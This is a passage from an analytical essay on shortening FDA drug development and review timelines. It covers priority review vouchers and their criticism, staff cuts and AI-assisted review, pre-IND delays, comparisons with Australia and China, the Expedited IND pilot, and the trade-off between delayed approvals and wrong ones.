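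Suppose reviewers spend three months on a drug's animal and manufacturing data while its last trial is still running, then two months on the trial's results. The official review lasts two months, although the staff worked for five. Patients get the drug three months sooner than if the whole review had started after the trial. The FDA's real-time trials could let reviewers examine results as a trial runs, too.

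None of this strictly requires a voucher. At least 9 of the 22 drugs were already in another expedited or special programme, by CSPI's count. The FDA approved one of the most important, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, without taking it to the council. Its review took about the usual time for breakthrough cancer drugs, according to McGovern.

### Favouritism and the end of new vouchers

Critics objected to how the FDA chose the drugs as much as to the speed of the reviews. According to CSPI, companies that had made pricing deals with the White House marketed ten of the 22 drugs. CSPI could find no stated reason for 13 of the vouchers. The FDA issued its selection guide only after choosing 18 drugs. In April 2026, President Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it announced three.

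These facts do not show that the FDA approved a drug it should have refused. Large companies are more likely than small ones to negotiate with the White House, and also more likely to have promising drugs. Affordability was an official criterion, so a company that agreed to lower its prices could qualify openly. But a price cut is no evidence that a drug works, and without published reasons nobody could check whether the most useful drugs were getting the fastest reviews. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called the programme "the worst of both worlds" because it risked political influence for what might be little practical benefit.

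The FDA said voucher drugs had to meet the same standards as other drugs. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, told reporters that the agency could not review an application in the usual detail in one to two months and lacked the resources to try (PBS). Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine is a partial counterexample. The FDA reviewed it in about three weeks, but that was for emergency authorisation, and the agency put other work aside.

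CSPI also cites research on drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, in which those from expedited pathways had a 38 per cent higher rate of later changes to their safety labels. This is weak evidence against quick reviews in particular, because some expedited pathways allow smaller or shorter trials. The missing data could explain the extra changes even if reviewers had taken as long as usual.

By November 2026 the programme had largely stopped. The FDA had awarded no vouchers since Makary resigned in May, and the council was dormant. One source told Reuters that companies could still apply but their applications would not advance. HHS denied that the FDA had shelved the programme, saying the pilot was continuing and the agency was using feedback from the June hearing to refine it.

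Career scientists again control the timelines for the nine drugs still in the programme, including a psilocybin treatment for depression from Compass Pathways. The company finished submitting its application in early November 2026. Under the voucher target, it could expect a decision by about January 2027. Under the ordinary timelines for a new molecule, the deadline would be around July 2027 with a priority review or November 2027 with a standard one. Not knowing which timeline will apply makes a fast route less valuable, because a company has to plan its factories and sales staff around a date.

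### Fewer reviewers and more AI

The FDA attempted these fast reviews while it was losing staff. Its drug centre lost nearly 20 per cent of its people to layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations, according to AP. If the number of applications stays the same, each remaining employee has nearly 25 per cent more work. In November 2026, the agency was still trying to fill more than 1,000 jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

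The FDA's leadership has been unstable too. Kyle Diamantas, who ran the food division, replaced Makary as acting commissioner. The White House nominated Heidi Overton for the permanent post in August and withdrew her name in November. Sara Brenner then took over as acting commissioner, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

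So far, reviews of new drugs show little sign of slowing. By the end of September 2025, the FDA had met its deadline for every new-molecule application it had acted on from that fiscal year. But many of that year's reviews were still under way, and a shortage can cause delays that review times don't include, such as slower answers to a company planning its next trial.

A voucher can also take reviewers' time away from other drugs. CSPI cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and still asked for more time. If ten reviewers set aside their other work to finish one application eight months early, and four other applications are each delayed by two months, the total waiting time is unchanged. The trade is worthwhile if the first drug helps patients much more than the others do, so it matters which drugs get vouchers.

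AI could reduce this conflict by letting each reviewer do more. FDA leaders have said that AI and centralising some functions will let the agency do more with fewer resources, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026). Congress created the foundation, a nonprofit, to support the FDA, and BIO, a biotechnology trade group, paid for the meeting on which the report is based.

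Much of a review suits AI. A program can rerun a sponsor's analysis, compare thousands of patient records with the summary tables and search for side effects that the sponsor grouped under different names. But only the company can explain a missing record, and someone still has to visit a factory and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. After a 20 per cent cut in staff, AI would have to remove a fifth of the work on each application just to restore the old pace. If AI also multiplied the number of applications, as Amodei expects, it would have to remove far more of that work to keep the wait from growing.

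A hurried review can delay a drug if it leads to a second round, which adds 829 days by Brown and colleagues' estimate. If a faster process saved 243 days (eight months) but raised the chance of a second round by 30 percentage points, it would save no time on average.

### The year before the first trial

Before submitting an IND, a sponsor can ask the FDA for a meeting to get advice. The average time from requesting that meeting to submitting the IND is 380 days, according to HHS, with a range of almost 700 days. The FDA then has 30 days to object. If the sponsor of the bone tablet requested a meeting on 1 January 2027 and took the average time, it would submit the IND in mid-January 2028 and could treat its first volunteer a month later, provided an ethics board and a site were ready.

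Waiting for the meeting with the FDA takes at most about 60 of those 380 days. For much of the rest, the sponsor is testing the drug in animals, learning to make it consistently and writing the trial protocol.

HHS believes some of this work is unnecessary at such an early stage. Some companies submit more than six months of stability data on the drug, although the FDA needs only enough to cover a short first trial. Others describe a full commercial manufacturing process for a drug that will probably never reach the market. Small companies do more than the rules require when they aren't sure what the rules require, because a clinical hold could delay them by months and alarm their investors.

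Operation TrialBlazer, the government's programme for speeding up trials, is meant to remove that uncertainty. The FDA has published a list of common misconceptions about manufacturing data and opened a telephone line for questions about Phase 1. It also plans to let developers reuse safety and manufacturing data from similar products and, in some cases, to accept tests in one animal species instead of two. HHS estimates that asking only for what a first trial needs could save sponsors "up to 6 to 12 months".

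Twelve months is almost the whole average interval, so a company could realistically save that much only if it was doing a lot of unnecessary work, or if it could also skip studies it now starts before asking for a meeting. An experienced company that already submits the minimum would save very little.

### Australia and China

HHS compares the American process with faster ones abroad, such as Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme. Under that scheme, a trial can begin less than 70 days after the sponsor finishes its protocol. An ethics committee reviews both the science and the ethics, and the sponsor notifies the national regulator instead of asking it to assess a full application. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that companies started 75 early cancer trials in Australia in 2022, up from 18 in 2012, and that most of the sponsors were small North American firms.

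The gap between 380 days and 70 overstates the difference between the two regulators. The Australian count starts with a finished protocol, after the company has done most of its animal tests and manufacturing, while the American count includes much of that work. Approval takes 21 to 28 days in Australia and 30 in the United States, which HHS calls comparable. Australia's advantage comes more from simpler documents and more centralised ethics review and enrollment.

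China made its process faster partly by expanding its drug regulator's staff from 200 reviewers in 2017 to 1,300 in 2024. Applicants must also commit to starting the trial within 12 weeks of submitting the application. According to a McKinsey report cited by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, Chinese companies get from early discovery to an IND 50 to 70 per cent faster than the rest of the world. McKinsey attributes this partly to efficient workflows, skilled staff and many specialised contractors, so new rules alone would not give American companies the same speed.

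Trials may also run faster in China once they begin. Mikhail, who heads the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biologics, says in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that Phase 1 trials that "may take up to two years" in the United States finish in nine months in China. This compares slow American trials with what may be ordinary Chinese ones, so the typical gap is probably smaller. China also lets doctors start trials of some advanced treatments, such as cell and gene therapies, under looser rules, which HHS acknowledges involves "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control".

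Many American companies already avoid the delay at home by running their first trial in Australia. Bringing those trials back would give American patients earlier access to experimental drugs and keep investment in the country, both of which HHS wants. But the drugs would reach the market sooner only if the American process became faster than the Australian one.

### The Expedited IND pilot

The most ambitious part of Operation TrialBlazer at this stage is a pilot in which each sponsor works with an outside research institution, such as a university hospital or a company that runs trials. The institution advises the sponsor on its animal tests, manufacturing and protocol, and the FDA comments on each part when it is ready. The FDA's review clock is still 30 days and still starts only when the sponsor submits the complete IND, as Wicks (2026) explains in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into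 Focus*.

Suppose the sponsor of the bone tablet finishes its animal tests in February, its manufacturing data in May and its protocol in August. Under the ordinary process, it submits everything in August and may learn in September that it has to repeat a four-month animal study. The first volunteer then waits until at least January. In the pilot, the FDA could raise the same problem in March, and the sponsor could repeat the study by July without delaying the submission. A sponsor whose animal tests were adequate would gain nothing from the early review.

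Handling the ethics review and contract talks alongside the FDA's 30-day review may save more time. An institution with its own hospital could start both from a draft protocol, so that they were nearly complete when the 30 days ended. HHS estimates that these steps cause delays of up to 13 months, although companies in the Tufts survey took an average of 26 weeks to set up a site they had used before.

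The FDA (2026) published the pilot's final design on 15 September and accepted applications until 30 October. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported that the agency planned to choose the outside institutions by the end of the year and receive the first INDs in 2027. Diamantas said in November that there was significant public interest. There are no results yet from any drug to show whether the pilot saves time.

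Industry groups supported the pilot's aim but questioned its method (Eglovitch, 2026, *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot*). BIO warned that the pilot would add a layer of review if the FDA had to check both the institution's advice and the data behind it. PhRMA asked what an institution would contribute when the FDA had already given enough advice at a meeting. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine feared that large companies would benefit most, because they already have ties to leading hospitals.

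BIO also wanted to separate the advisers' work from ethics review and the running of trial sites. In *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program*, the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, makes a similar request for a different reason. It wants to bar anyone who advises a sponsor from also judging whether the trial is ethical. An institution paid to get a trial started has a reason to overlook problems. But leaving ethics review and the running of sites out of the pilot would give up much of the time it might save. A hospital could instead assign advice and ethics review to different staff, and publish its financial interests.

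ACRO (2026), which represents companies that run trials for sponsors, urged the FDA to publish how long Phase 1 applications took before the pilot and how long they take with each kind of institution. That comparison could mislead, because well-prepared sponsors may be more likely to apply. A fairer test would choose the pilot's participants at random from the suitable applicants, then compare the time to the first volunteer between those chosen and those not chosen. It should also measure how long Phase 1 itself takes. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that enrollment in Phase 1 trials took five months longer in 2023 than in 2019, which would cancel most of a six-month saving.

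### Notification instead of permission

Teslo would go further and let sponsors of early trials notify the FDA instead of asking its permission, as in Australia. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's report also recommends a notification pathway for Phase 1. An American IND already takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so removing that wait would save only one month. A larger time saving would have to come from letting sponsors submit less than the detailed package needed for a full FDA review.

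Making trials easier to start could save more time than the figure for a single drug suggests if, as Teslo argues, researchers and AI models have to learn from small early trials. If researchers had to try three drugs in sequence, each based on results from the last, saving nine months before each drug's first trial would bring the third result 27 months sooner. A faster final review would save time only once, for the drug that succeeds.

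The main objection is that the first volunteers would bear the risk, and healthy people in a Phase 1 trial get no medical benefit from the drug. A notification system also needs somebody else to do the FDA's scientific review. Participants in the Reagan-Udall meeting said that Australia's ethics committees have the staff to assess animal data and trial designs. An American ethics board without a toxicologist could not take over that work safely.

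The participants also suggested matching the requirements to the risk. A familiar kind of drug in very ill patients would need fewer tests, while a drug for a new target in healthy volunteers would need the full set. That would protect volunteers when the least is known about a drug, but the most original drugs, including those aimed at targets that only AI has identified, would gain the least.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei calls for faster approval of AI-designed drugs. The fact that AI designed a molecule does not by itself show whether it is safe. It would matter if AI-designed drugs worked much more often than others, because fewer of those that passed a trial would then be ineffective. The few Phase 2 results so far do not justify assuming that they do. A regulator could instead offer the faster route to any developer whose predictions had proved reliable in earlier trials, whether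 or not it used AI.

### Wrong approvals and delays

Delaying a good drug can kill people, just as approving a harmful one can. Suppose 100 drugs await approval, of which 98 would each save 1,000 lives a year and two have a fatal flaw that only a long review would find. Cutting eight months from every review would save about 65,000 lives. The faster reviews would still save more lives than they lost unless the two flawed drugs killed more than 32,000 people each before doctors stopped using them.

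The answer changes if most of the drugs are only slightly better than existing treatments. If each good drug saved ten lives a year instead of 1,000, the faster reviews would save about 650 lives, and two flawed drugs that killed 330 people each would outweigh that benefit. This is an argument for giving the fastest reviews to the drugs with the largest benefits, and for choosing those drugs on medical grounds alone.

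Regulators have reasons to worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one. Doctors can often identify patients whom a drug has injured, and journalists can ask who approved it. Few families know that a relative would have lived if a drug had arrived eight months earlier. The FDA's best-known success is Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, and hardly anyone remembers an official for approving a good drug a few months sooner. Fixed deadlines give regulators a reason to move faster because they make delay visible.

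Asking for less evidence before approval, for example by accepting a weak surrogate or a single small pivotal trial, is usually riskier than reviewing the same evidence faster. At the death rates in CAST, a trial of heart rhythm drugs, giving encainide or flecainide to 100,000 similar patients for ten months would cause about 4,800 extra deaths. Reviewers could have studied the drugs' effect on heartbeats for another year without finding this danger, because it appeared only when researchers counted deaths.

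If regulators ask for less evidence before Phase 1, a mistake would endanger a few dozen volunteers under close observation, while a mistake at final approval could reach millions of people before anyone noticed. The case for easing requirements is therefore stronger before Phase 1 than at final approval, as long as volunteers know which tests the company has skipped.

### The months saved

The table compares the possible savings with the illustrative 15-year path. Each saving is close to the most that the change could achieve for one drug.

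| Change (illustrative) | Months saved | Share of 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Priority review instead of standard | 4 | 2% |
| Two-month review instead of priority | 6 | 3% |
| Two-month review instead of standard | 10 | 6% |
| Clearer requirements before the IND (HHS estimate) | 6 to 12 | 3 to 7% |
| No 30-day wait after the IND | 1 | Less than 1% |
| Ethics review and contracts during IND preparation | Up to 6 | 3% |

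A drug that saved the most time possible both before trials and at review, with a two-month review instead of a standard one, would reach patients 23 to 29 months sooner. That is more than the low estimate of the time saved by AI's 18-month search for rentosertib, and reforms like these could also help drugs developed without AI. The whole process would still take about 13 years.

Cutting a month from review saves a larger share of the total time as the other steps get shorter. If AI made research ten times faster, the whole process would take 10.5 years, and cutting ten months from review would save 8 per cent of that. If human testing also took half as long, the same cut would save 14 per cent. Amodei's forecast allows about one year for trials and approval together. A standard review would take that whole year, and a priority review would leave only four months for all human trials.
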